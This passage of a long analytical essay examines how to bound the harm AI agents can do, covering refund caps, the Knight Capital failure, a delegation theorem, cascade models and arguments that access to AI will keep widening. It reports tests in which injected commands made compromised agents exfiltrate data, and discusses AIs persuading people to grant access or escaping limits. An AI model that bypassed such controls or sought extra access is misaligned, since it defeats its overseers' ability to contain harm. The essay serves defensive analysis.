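The calculation contains no probabilities. The true loss would probably be smaller, because some of the 500 customers would deserve their refunds. If the company lowers the largest refund to $100, the same formula gives a maximum loss of $50,000.

Most of the protection comes from the cap on the number of refunds. Without it, an agent that issued one $200 refund every second could pay out about $17.3 million between daily reviews. The cap would stop that agent after a little over eight minutes, perhaps hours before the next review.

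The simple formula is easy to misapply. If the reviewer takes the weekend off, the agent can pay out $300,000 between Friday's review and Monday's. If she reviews every day at noon but the payment service resets its count at midnight, the agent could pay 500 refunds in the afternoon and another 500 the next morning, which raises the maximum between reviews to $200,000. The company can fix this by resetting the count only after each review, or by counting refunds over the previous 24 hours instead of by calendar day. Reviewing twice a day doesn't halve the maximum, because the agent could make all 500 payments between two reviews.

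The reviewer also has to recognise the bad refunds. If they look like good ones, she will approve the day's work and the count will start again. A month of this could cost $3 million without ever exceeding the daily limit. The bound covers only direct payments.

These traps don't undermine the method, because each depends on facts about clocks, counters and working hours that the company can check in an afternoon. That is much easier than finding out what a language model will do under every possible instruction.

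### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its trading software sent unintended orders. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the case shows what can happen when an automated system works fast and has no effective stop. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

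Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The system ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. The new code reused the signal that had switched on the old function.

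When the market opened, 212 ordinary customer orders went to the eighth server. The server no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back, at a loss if prices rose. Knight eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute the system ran.

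Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but it hadn't connected the account to any control that could block new orders. Staff had to watch its main monitoring tool themselves, because the tool raised no automatic alarm, and it didn't show the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, and the firm had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned. Before trading began, 97 automatic emails had mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them.

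In terms of the refund calculation, Knight had a very high payment rate and could not reliably predict how long it would take someone to stop the payments. Its $2 million limit was only recorded, so it did not bound the losses. Knight already knew how to enforce a limit, since it automatically shut down some of another trading group's strategies when their losses exceeded one.

Connecting the limit would have helped enormously, but it wouldn't have capped the loss at exactly $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a delay of one second in stopping the orders could have more than doubled the position that the limit allowed. Orders already on their way to the exchanges might also have gone through, and the SEC noted that Knight's position limits took no account of outstanding orders. A careful bound has to add this overshoot:

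maximum = limit + rate × time needed to stop

A limit on positions also limits losses only indirectly. Someone who buys $2 million of shares can lose at most $2 million, but someone who sells borrowed shares can lose more than their original value, because the price of buying them back has no upper limit.

### When an agent delegates

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. The refund agent might use one helper to look up an order and another to write to the customer. If each helper received new permissions of its own, nobody could say how much access a single request might create.

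The delegation theorem in *Bounded Agents*, a paper from August 2026 by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, is meant to prevent this. Its starting point is a chain of authority from the human user, *p*₀, to the first agent, *p*₁, and on to each helper. The maximal blast radius of the agent at position *i* is:

BRmax(*pᵢ*) = R(S(*pᵢ*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ βmax(*pᵢ*) − βconsumed(*pᵢ*)}

Here R(S(*pᵢ*)) is the set of resources that the agent has permission to use, blast(*r*) is the damage score of resource *r*, and βmax(*pᵢ*) is the agent's damage budget, of which it has already used βconsumed(*pᵢ*). The blast radius is whatever the agent may use and can still afford. The theorem is that a helper's set always lies within its parent's:

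BRmax(*pᵢ*) ⊆ BRmax(*pᵢ₋₁*)

The proof is short. A helper's permissions are the overlap between its parent's permissions and those of its own role, so it can't gain a resource that its parent lacked. Its budget can't be larger than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already spent counts against it, so the helper can't have more left. So the parent could have used anything that the helper has the permissions and budget to use. The same reasoning applies at every further step, however long the chain.

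Muruaga gives illustrative scores of 0.40 to a shared team document, 0.72 to a customer's personal record and 0.88 to a company's main database. Suppose an agent has permission for all three and has used 0.14 of its starting budget of 1.0. It has 0.86 left, so it can open the customer record but not the database. If it then calls a helper, Muruaga's suggested default gives the helper 70 percent of the agent's starting budget, or 0.70. The helper also inherits the 0.14 already used, which leaves it 0.56, so an attacker who took it over could open the document but neither of the other two.

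A helper must inherit the amount its parent has already used. If the parent had used 0.60 of its budget, it would have 0.40 left and could no longer open the customer record. A helper that started with a fresh budget of 0.70 would have more left than its parent, so the parent could regain access it had lost by delegating. The software that deducts from the budget must therefore sit outside the agents and keep one running total down the chain. It must also work out each helper's permissions itself and use the same score for a resource throughout.

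Given those conditions, the theorem holds for any agent, however capable or badly behaved. It supports the useful guarantee that delegation doesn't create new reach.

### What the theorem leaves out

The blast radius in the theorem is a set of resources, not an amount of harm, so reducing it does not always make a system much safer. If a helper loses access to the calendar and the stock list but keeps the payment service, its blast radius is smaller, but it can still reach almost all the money.

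The theorem also compares each agent only with its parent, so it doesn't account for what several helpers can do together. Suppose the refund agent starts ten helpers, each with permission to pay 500 refunds of $200. None of them can reach more than its parent, but together they can pay out $1 million. The company can prevent this by counting all ten helpers' refunds toward a single limit, but that is an extra requirement that someone has to build and check.

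The company deploying the agents assigns the scores. Muruaga suggests giving 40 percent of the weight to how many people or systems a resource affects, 40 percent to how hard the damage is to undo and 20 percent to how sensitive the data are. Sending an external email then scores 0.78, slightly above the 0.72 for a customer's personal record. With weights of 20, 20 and 60 percent, the email falls to 0.64 and the record rises to 0.86. An agent with 0.75 left in its budget could open the record but not send the email under the first set of weights, and the reverse is true under the second. Muruaga requires only that a resource that is worse on all three counts must not get a lower score. Both sets of weights meet this requirement, and the theorem holds for both.

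Adding up scores can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent that reads a confidential document and then emails a supplier may leak the document, even though both actions are part of its ordinary work. Neither action alone would have caused the leak, so the sum of their scores has little to do with the damage.

Muruaga deals with this through a separate rule that lists pairs of actions no agent may complete within one session. He proves that if every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, and the software checks actions one at a time, no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome. The list has to be complete. When he tested it on 544 attempts to steal data, the full list blocked all of them, but 39.9 percent succeeded after he removed a single pair.

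In another test, he assumed that the attacker had already compromised the model. He took 609 pairings of an ordinary task with an attack and inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without his controls, depending on the setting, and never with them. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive actions and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for unwanted changes, such as altering a scheduled payment. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the harmful action was of the same type as the one the user had asked for. These results are good evidence for the position's central claim because they didn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

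The controls do much less against harm that needs only one permitted action. Of a further 510 attacks of this kind, 60.4 percent got past the controls. Muruaga's system checks the type of action an agent takes and the resource it acts on, but not details such as the amount of a payment or who receives it, so it treats a refund to the wrong person the same as a refund to the right one. The theorem therefore can't limit the size of a payment, and the company also needs the dollar limits in the payment service.

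Muruaga acknowledges that an agent can also avoid the list by reading the document in one session and sending it in another, because the record of past actions covers only one session. He designed the adaptive attacks himself, ran every test on artificial tasks and hasn't had a computer check the proofs.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the enforcement works. In Muruaga's model, the attacker can take over an agent but can't break into the software that makes and enforces the decisions, or forge its signatures. That is a fair assumption for a proof about permissions, but it leaves out one of the main ways a limit can fail. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in penetration tests of many general-purpose computers, testers had always found ways to reach forbidden information, even on systems whose designers had made security a priority. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are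 "logically impossible to defeat" may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. They also explained that it is hard to show that a system prevents all unauthorized use, because that requires showing that its designers anticipated every threat.

This brings back the problem of missing branches in another form, because the assessor must now list every route to the money instead of every way the agent might misbehave. She can probably do that for a payment service with one entrance. But if the agent has a web browser, permission to run code and a dozen sets of credentials, listing every route may be as hard as listing every kind of misbehaviour, and a limit on its spending account would then be a poor guide to the worst it could do.

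### The cost in usefulness

Limits on access also stop agents from doing some useful work. Muruaga measured this on 949 pairings of a task with an attack, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when his software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved the actions that were waiting only for approval.

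The results behind this average vary widely by type of task. In travel booking, the limits with simulated approval did not measurably reduce task completion. In banking, which most resembles the refund agent's work, the agent completed 68.8 percent of the tasks without limits, 58.8 percent with limits and simulated approval, and 50.0 percent under the strict version. The strict limits stopped it from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. Real approval would hinder the agent more than simulated approval did, because people take time to answer and sometimes answer wrongly.

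Defenders of the position reply that a company should fit limits to the work. If the shop never pays more than 300 refunds a day, a cap of 500 won't interfere with ordinary use. If a clerk handles refunds over $200 and one in fifty is that large, the clerk will have six to deal with on a day with 300 requests. Limits are a serious burden mainly when the company can't predict what the agent will need, which also means it can't predict what the agent might do.

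Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action is usually a mistake. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. Monitoring, automatic stops and reversible actions cost less because they involve people only when something is wrong. Reversibility is especially valuable for the refund agent. If the bank holds each payment overnight, the company can let the agent pay more refunds and cancel the bad ones in the morning.

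Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies will accept much of the cost willingly, since a badly controlled AI system makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records or laxer habits. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to the product. A leaked address may likewise be hard to trace, unlike a wrong refund.

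Kletz found that companies may not adopt a safer design even when it saves money. Higee, a compact rotating machine that could replace distillation columns, could halve the capital cost of the equipment while holding a smaller amount of dangerous liquid. Few companies bought it, because distillation was a small part of a project's total cost and no project manager wanted to risk a delay by being the first to try something new.

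## The view that coupling carries harm past local limits

A payment limit doesn't cover harm that spreads through the records the refund agent writes. For example, if the agent wrongly marks a customer's account as fraudulent, a lender that relies on that record may refuse her credit, and other shops may cancel her orders.

People who worry about coupling accept that local limits often work. They argue that the worst incident also depends on how the systems interact, which an assessor won't discover by checking each limit separately.

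### Normal accidents

This argument comes from nuclear power. In 1979 much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident and later a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999). He traced accidents like this one to two features of the whole system rather than to a bad part or a careless operator.

One feature is interactive complexity, which means that failures can combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand at the time. The other is tight coupling. A tightly coupled process runs fast and in a fixed order, with little spare equipment or staff, and operators can't pause it or isolate a failed part. Designers must therefore plan in advance how to recover from failures, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can wait, change the order of work or improvise.

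Perrow describes a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, that grazed a wreck in the Mississippi that was closer to the surface than the charts indicated. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. When a trained fire crew later opened a door, a series of explosions drove them back. The explosions came from three "empty" gas tanks that someone had stored behind the door, though the fire crew blamed gas from the oil.

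Nobody had designed a connection between the oil tank and the engine room. They were simply close together.

Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. If a system is complex but slow, people have time to work out what has gone wrong, and if it is fast but simple, they can rehearse the right response. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because he concludes that a system of this kind will eventually have one, not because they are common.

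Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers kept responding to common-cause failures by adding components, and that the added complexity was a main source of such failures. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

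A company could make the same mistake with a second AI agent that checks the refund agent's work. The checker needs access to customer records and the power to freeze accounts. It may read the same false record as the refund agent and approve the error, or misread a good record and freeze an account that the refund agent would have left alone.

In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow wrote that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because nobody can make them safe.

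### Applying the theory to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply Perrow's theory to AI because AI components make a system harder to understand. They accept that the harm from AI at the time was limited by the power people had put directly under its control. But automated systems had begun to interact with people and with each other in real time, which makes failures harder to analyse.

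They take one example from the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Unlike simpler controllers, these could work well for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. During the quiet period, the controller had received too little varied information to keep its estimates accurate, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied new information, and the controller settled. An operator who had never seen this happen would not have known what was wrong.

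Others have raised related concerns without relying on Perrow. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect knock-on effects when large numbers of AI assistants interact. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation between nuclear powers, but add that well-used automation could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. Automation can therefore loosen or tighten coupling, depending on whether people use the time it saves to think or to act sooner.

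These are arguments by analogy and don't measure how far an AI failure would spread.

### Counting the failures

Suppose many shops run refund agents that share customer records, and each has the $100,000 bound between reviews from the earlier example. Let *R* be the average number of further shops in which each failure causes another. The first failure causes *R* more on average, each of those causes another *R*, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

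1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

An *R* of 0.5 gives two failures on average, and an *R* of 0.9 gives ten. If every failure costs the full $100,000, the expected loss is $200,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second, even though no shop has exceeded its limit.

The actual total can exceed the expected total, because some failures happen to spread much further than others. The last column of the table shows how much further, assuming that each failure has many small, independent chances of spreading, so that the number of new failures it causes follows a Poisson distribution.

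| *R* | Expected failures | Expected loss | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $200,000 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | $500,000 | about 1 in 700 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $1 million | about 1 in 60 |
| 0.95 | 20 | $2 million | about 1 in 25 |

At an *R* of 0.9, more than half of incidents end after one or two shops, but about one in 60 reaches more than 100 shops and costs over $10 million. Someone who had seen ten incidents would probably not have seen one that large, and might conclude that they stay small.

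If *R* is 1 or more, the terms of the sum stop shrinking, so the formula no longer gives a finite total. At an *R* of 1.1, about 82 percent of incidents still die out early by chance, but the rest keep growing until they run out of shops to affect. The size of the connected population is then the only dependable limit. With 5,000 shops, that limit is 5,000 × $100,000, or $500 million.

That is also the true maximum when *R* is below 1, although a loss that large is then extremely unlikely. This maximum holds if every shop's limit works, no shop fails twice before its next review, and nobody outside the 5,000 shops loses anything. The last condition may not hold, because the lender that refused the customer credit is not one of those shops.

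### Why networks can fail abruptly

The branching calculation gives every failure the same chance of spreading. In a real network, the chance depends on how many connections each member has and how many failures it can tolerate.

Duncan Watts modelled how failures spread through a network in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002). Each member of his network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is 18 percent, a member with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent. A member with six neighbours survives one failure but not two.

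At that setting, large cascades are possible when members have between one and about six neighbours on average. Below this range, the network is in too many separate pieces for a failure to travel far, and above it, most members have enough healthy neighbours to survive the failure of one. Just below the top of this range, almost every failure dies out quickly, but a rare one, which need not look any different from the rest, brings down nearly the whole network.

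In this model, extra connections protect members because each neighbour then has less influence on them. An agent that acts on a single false record gets no such protection, so for AI agents, more connections may only add ways to fail.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. Its example is the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power stations and the communications network that controlled them disabled each other in turn. In the model, each power station is paired with a communications node, and neither works without the other. Each must also stay connected to the main body of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partner nodes fail too, which cuts off other communications nodes and so disables more power stations.

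Suppose the members of each network have four random connections on average. As members are removed at random, a single network of this kind shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until it has lost 75 percent of them. Under Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, two interdependent networks collapse when one of them initially loses only about 39 percent of its members. After an initial loss of 30 percent, about 56 percent of the members still work. That share falls to about 31 percent just before the collapse and to almost zero just after it.

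An assessor who disabled 10, 20 and then 30 percent of one network in such a system would see it cope each time, and could easily underestimate how close it was to collapse. Neither model contains AI agents, and real companies don't connect their systems at random, so these percentages don't apply directly to AI. But the models show why an assessor shouldn't assume that a system which survives small failures will fail gradually under larger ones.

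### Direct and effective radius

A permissions audit usually lists what each agent can access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that it should also list what each agent could reach by influencing other agents. He compares an agent's direct radius, based on its own permissions, with its effective radius, which adds the permissions of agents it can influence.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, like folders on a computer. The whole company is at level 0, with broad divisions at level 1, departments at level 2 and teams at level 3. The distance between two resources depends on *D*, the level of the smallest unit that contains both:

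distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Sensitivity is a score from 1 to 2. Each step up the tree quadruples the distance, so resources in different departments are much further apart than resources in the same one. An agent's radius is the greatest distance between any two resources it can act on.

In Parisel's example, an agent can write to the wire-transfer system and to a queue that authorizes software releases. Both belong to the finance department, at level 2. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the agent's direct radius is 1.75 ÷ 32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads the queue and can also read the release manifest in the engineering department. Finance and engineering are both in the operations division, at level 1. Once the second agent's permissions count as part of the first agent's reach, the first agent's effective radius is 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.219, which is four times its direct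 radius, although neither agent has received a new permission.

The company in the example allows each agent a radius of up to 0.5, and both agents are within that limit. Parisel's method still flags them as a pair, because the first agent can authorize the release that the second can access. A reviewer who looked at one agent at a time would miss this connection.

This radius, like the blast radius in Muruaga's theorem, measures reach rather than harm. Reading a file and deleting it have the same radius, and Parisel's model leaves out financial loss. So a fourfold increase in radius doesn't mean four times the loss.

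The effective radius also depends on a threshold the company chooses. Parisel counts one agent as influencing another only if a channel connects them and the distance involved is at least 0.21875. If the company raised the threshold to 0.22, the link in this example would disappear and the first agent's effective radius would fall back to 0.055, even though the agents could influence each other just as much as before. Parisel tested the method only on an invented company, and he says that a link in his model doesn't prove that one agent actually influences the other. The list of flagged pairs is probably more useful than the radius, because a security engineer can use it to decide which connections to check.

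### Measuring and testing the theory

Coupling is hard to measure. Perrow lists tendencies of tightly coupled systems, such as little slack and a fixed order of steps, but gives no scale. He also observes that people rarely notice how tightly things are coupled until something fails. An assessor could try to estimate *R* instead, but small errors matter. If she estimates 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, she will expect half as many failures as she should.

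The theory is also hard to refute. A plant that runs for 40 years without a serious accident doesn't contradict it, since Perrow claims only that an accident will happen eventually. Williams and Yampolskiy report a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident probably won't happen while the system is in use.

It is also unclear which accidents count as normal accidents. In 2011 Perrow presented Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he wrote that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, because the people in charge hadn't tried hard to be safe. He pointed to the Fukushima operator's admission that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. New facts can justify a change of view, but if negligence means an accident isn't normal,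 nobody can classify it until investigators have finished, and investigators of large disasters usually find some negligence.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal beforehand but failed to act for organizational, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that unforeseeable interactions caused these disasters. They expect the same failure to act on known hazards with AI, and recommend changes such as senior safety roles and rewards for employees who look for problems.

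This is a strong objection to Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable, but a weaker one to the argument about severity. Tight coupling makes a failure spread further whether or not anyone predicted the failure. Perrow himself wrote that complexity and coupling had made Fukushima and similar disasters worse but had not caused them.

### Organizations that seldom fail

Some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid called them high-reliability organizations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes what these organizations have in common. They study near misses and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder for problems. They seek several explanations for anything unusual. A small group always watches how the whole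 operation is running. Staff practise dealing with surprises, and anyone can halt the work.

Dulac and colleagues reply that the best-known examples aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, controlling how aircraft pass between them, and keeping enough space between planes for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. These cases support Perrow's theory, because the organizations avoided the combination of complexity and tight coupling that he warned about. However, Dietterich's list also includes nuclear plants, which Perrow considers both complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues don't explain why most of those have run safely.

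Good organizations can also get worse. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time. The system becomes looser and seems to work well until an emergency requires close coordination again, which staff no longer know how to do.

Dietterich concludes from this research that AI should not be deployed where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 wanted people and gave 2,451 false alarms. With careful procedures, officers might be able to check every alarm at such events. But an officer with a body camera can't do that while facing someone he believes is armed, so Dietterich would not give him face recognition.

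High reliability mostly makes accidents less frequent, but it doesn't cap the damage one accident can do. The authority to halt work is an exception because stopping early limits the damage, though how much it prevents depends on how soon someone notices the problem.

### Loosening the connections

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to make systems safer, adding backups. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, and these changes often make a system less complex. They point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

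Perrow describes an early example of such a design. In the nineteenth century, DuPont made gunpowder beside the Brandywine river in Delaware, where explosions were frequent. It built the walls facing the river from flimsy material, so that a blast would go out over the water and spare the neighbouring sheds.

A group of shops could limit the spread of a failure by dividing their shared records into separate cells. If 5,000 shops form 100 cells of 50, and nothing passes between cells, a failure that starts in one cell can cost at most 50 × $100,000, or $5 million, compared with $500 million without the cells. Nobody needs to know *R* to calculate this limit, but it holds only if the cells stay separate, and a single login service or copy of the customer database would connect all 100 again.

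Delays work by reducing *R*. Suppose each shop holds new fraud warnings overnight before sharing them, and a clerk catches half of the false ones. An *R* of 0.9 falls to 0.45, and the expected number of failures falls from ten to fewer than two. The maximum is still $5 million per cell, since the clerk might miss every false warning.

Cells don't help if a flawed update reaches all of them at once, as in a common-cause failure. The supplier can instead update one cell first and wait before updating the others. This limits the damage to one cell if the flaw appears during the wait. A three-day wait won't reveal a flaw that makes the agent go wrong only at the end of the month.

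Automatic stops can halt a cascade faster than a person could. For example, a cell might stop sharing records when its agents flag five times as many customers as usual. But a stop is also a new component of the kind Perrow warned about, and it may cause another failure if other systems can't work without the shared records. The shops need to decide in advance what each system will do when the records stop arriving, and test those responses.

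All these measures give up some speed or convenience. Dulac and colleagues say that designers choose tight coupling because it often makes a system more efficient or lets it do more, though a simpler, looser design can usually achieve the same basic goals. Owners may also remove a barrier once it starts to cost them money. After the Great Depression, American law separated commercial banking from investment banking, which gave the financial system some of the protection that separate cells provide. In 1999 the government allowed one firm to do both. Perrow argues that the riskier and more profitable investment business then came to dominate those firms, and that tight coupling allowed failures to cascade through the financial system in 2008.

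## The view that limits on access will not last

The law that separated commercial from investment banking reduced risk only while it was in force. Stix and colleagues expect the limits they recommend for AI systems to weaken in a similar way. If they are right, a bound that is correct when an assessor calculates it can be wrong a few years later.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to keep getting more capable, including in ways that could help them escape human control. A more capable system is also worth more to its owner if it has permission to act. For example, a refund agent's ability to negotiate with suppliers earns the company nothing until the agent has access to the contracts. A company that limits access may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Stix and colleagues therefore think that even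 organizations that start carefully will grant wider access over time, and in more sensitive settings.

Eventually some system will have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, or will be able to get that access for itself. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

A malfunction would trigger the incident. It could be misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault with no wrong goal behind it. For instance, when users asked some early GPT models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute". Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never have a fault like this while in service.

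Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state is very unlikely to avoid a loss of control forever. Every new model, tool or setting changes the risk, so they call each deployment "a roll of the dice." They count any loss of control that costs more than $1.4 billion, so they are not claiming that extinction is likely.

Stix and colleagues argue that because nobody can prove a malfunction will never happen, society should assume, as a precaution, that one will. This is the weakest step in the argument. Assuming so may be sensible for planners, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Most malfunctions are harmless, as the strange answer about "distribute" was.

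### What "eventually" means

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for an agent's repeated steps also applies if each step is a year. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent over a century and approaches 100 percent over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 2 percent (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

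The table shows how much depends on the path the risk takes. Every row starts at 1 percent in the first year.

| Risk in later years | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Total with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 5 percent a year | 12% | over 99% | certain |
| Stays the same | 10% | 63% | certain |
| Shrinks by 5 percent a year | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
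| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 3% | 5% | certain |

In the last row, the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third, and so on. The risk falls too slowly for the total to level off, so a disaster is mathematically certain to happen eventually. But it would take more than 10²⁹ years for the chance of one having happened to reach 50 percent. As with Perrow's claim about accidents, the claim that a disaster will eventually happen can be true and still not matter for practical planning.

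The yearly risk is roughly the number of deployments times the average risk of each. If the number of deployments doubles every year, the average risk must halve each year to keep the total constant, and fall by three-quarters for the total to halve. The argument therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than access grows, which Stix and colleagues don't measure.

### Operators widen access

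Access can grow in three ways. Operators may grant more, the AI may persuade someone to grant it, or the AI may get past the limit without anyone's consent. Operators are already granting more, and this requires no unusual ability from the AI.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available tools for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41 to 50 percent. Such tools are especially hard to limit, because a browser that can download an invoice can also download malware. The number of tool packages able to make payments rose from 47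 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Over those 13 months, total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. If every download carried the same risk, the risk per download would have had to fall by more than 99 percent to keep the total risk from rising. But rapid growth is unsurprising for a new standard, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool. Most of the tools that change something were for work with moderate stakes. In high-stakes occupations, they usually handled the less dangerous tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorizing prescriptions.

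People also supervise agents differently as they get used to them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. This can work well for code that is easy to restore, but interrupting a payment helps only if it happens before the money leaves.

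The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, access can widen a good deal without further technical progress. Anthropic also reports elsewhere that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

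Some of the evidence is reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements and couldn't see everything its customers had built. Human involvement was also less common for the most complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest (87 percent).

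Surveys of businesses show the commercial pressure that Stix and colleagues describe. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 87 percent of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies say that AI projects need faster authorization to stay competitive. Of those, 91 percent also want more effective controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49 percent can audit everything the agents do. AI systems may also have more access than official permissions show. In the first survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company reported uploading company information to an AI app despite knowing the security implications, because blocking access "doesn't work".

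Other surveys suggest that companies can also tighten limits on agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organizations using autonomous agents, the share that let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect who answered. In a November study of large American companies by PYMNTS, a business news and research firm, 89 percent used AI agents, but only 20 percent would let them complete tasks, even with approval.

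EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives a possible reason why better safety might not reduce total risk. EY, a consultancy, surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 21 percent of organizations let agents initiate financial transactions. Only 6 percent could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54 percent trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and companies with good controls may be right to trust their agents more. Still, a company that responds to better controls by granting more access loses some of the safety it gained.

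### Persuading someone to grant access

An agent might also ask for more access and give convincing reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the result of a chat unrelated to politics.

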